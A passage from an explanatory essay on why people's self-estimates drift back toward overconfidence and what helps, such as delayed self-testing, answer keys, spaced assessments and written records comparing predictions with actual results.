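The study compared different people at the two times, so it doesn't prove that anyone learned the right answer and then went back to the wrong one. Some may never have taken in the correction. It also concerns facts rather than people's opinions of their own ability. Still, it suggests that people can return to a mistaken belief for reasons other than wanting to think well of themselves, since few have a personal stake in a wrong answer about science. An old belief may simply be easier to remember than a recent correction.

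A test straight after a lesson can be misleading. A first-aid student who got one step wrong and then saw the right method may do it correctly that afternoon but go back to her old way a few weeks later. She may not find out unless someone tests her again.

### What people can do between results

Self-testing has the best evidence of the measures people could use when results are scarce. Bjork and colleagues describe experiments in which people studied pairs of words, then judged how likely they were to remember the second word when shown the first. When people made this judgement after a delay and saw only the first word, the correlation with what they later remembered was over .9. It was below .6 when they judged straight after studying or with both words visible. Some of the improvement may not be better self-knowledge, because recalling a word also makes it easier to remember later.

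Judging the attempt one has just made also helps. In *Learners Ability to Decide What Not to Study*, people tried to recall an item before they decided whether to study it again. Those who first rated their confidence in that attempt made better decisions than those who predicted how well they would remember the item later.

An answer key should help further, because people can't always recognise their own wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. Kruger and Dunning's logic training worked much like an answer key and corrected most of the lowest scorers' overestimation of their test scores, but the Dutch pupils who saw correct answers while learning genetics did not judge themselves significantly more accurately. Adding up the score is probably also worthwhile, because Molenaar's pupils learned after every problem whether they were right, yet their estimates of their percentage of right answers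 were still off by 10 to 15 points on average.

People benefit from finding gaps in their knowledge only if they then work on them. *Knowing what you don’t know can help your grades improve*, from Science News Explores, reports that the lowest grades improved by 10 percent among chemistry students who saw exactly what they did not know and how to tackle it. Because the students got both kinds of help, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better self-knowledge.

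In Zimmermann's study, telling people to expect a later assessment almost completely prevented the drift back. A manager could easily do the same by setting the date of the next review during the current one. But this was a single experiment with a one-month wait, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last a year or persist after several reviews.

The case for spacing out tests to improve self-estimates is only inferred, because researchers do not seem to have tested the idea by randomly varying the time between repeated results. Bjork and colleagues report that spreading practice over time improves memory, which should at least slow the loss of skill between tests. In the illustration above, spacing also helps directly. If a fifth of the correction wears off each month, a student who takes four tests spread evenly over each year overestimates herself by about 7.7 points on average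 over the year. If she takes all four in a single week each year, she overestimates herself by about 10 points, because her self-estimate drifts back over the rest of the year. These figures depend on all the assumptions of the illustration.

The benefit of a written record of predictions and results is also mostly inferred, though there are good reasons to expect one. Ngai and Gilbert's participants remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they had been, and the store managers remembered their rankings as better than they were. A record would prevent both errors. It would also let people with few results combine them, even if they had forgotten the earlier ones.

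Suppose someone predicted 80, 78, 82 and 79 on four yearly assessments and scored 66, 70, 64 and 68. She overestimated herself by about 13 points on average. If luck moves each score by about 10 points, that average could easily be off by 5, so her true overestimation might be 8 points or 18. She still has good reason to lower her next prediction by around 10 points. She could hardly have ruled out bad luck from the last assessment alone, when her prediction was 11 points too high.

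But a record can't help people who know their results and disregard them. The chess players had public ratings, and the bridge players learned before each new session how accurate their last predictions had been. Both groups remained overconfident. Comparing predictions with grades also did nothing extra for the Dutch pupils in their French classes. And in a course that put a lot of emphasis on accurate self-evaluation, predictions improved mainly among the stronger students, according to The Learning Scientists' *Can Students Accurately Evaluate their own Test Performance?*

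A record of past results might work better if people used it to make their predictions instead of only looking at it afterwards. They could start from their average past result and change it only for a reason they can write down, such as a new course or a different kind of test. This would have made Foster's students and many of the store managers more accurate, since their past results predicted the next one better than their own predictions did. But this assumes they would have followed the rule, and people who feel sure they will do better next time may not want to.
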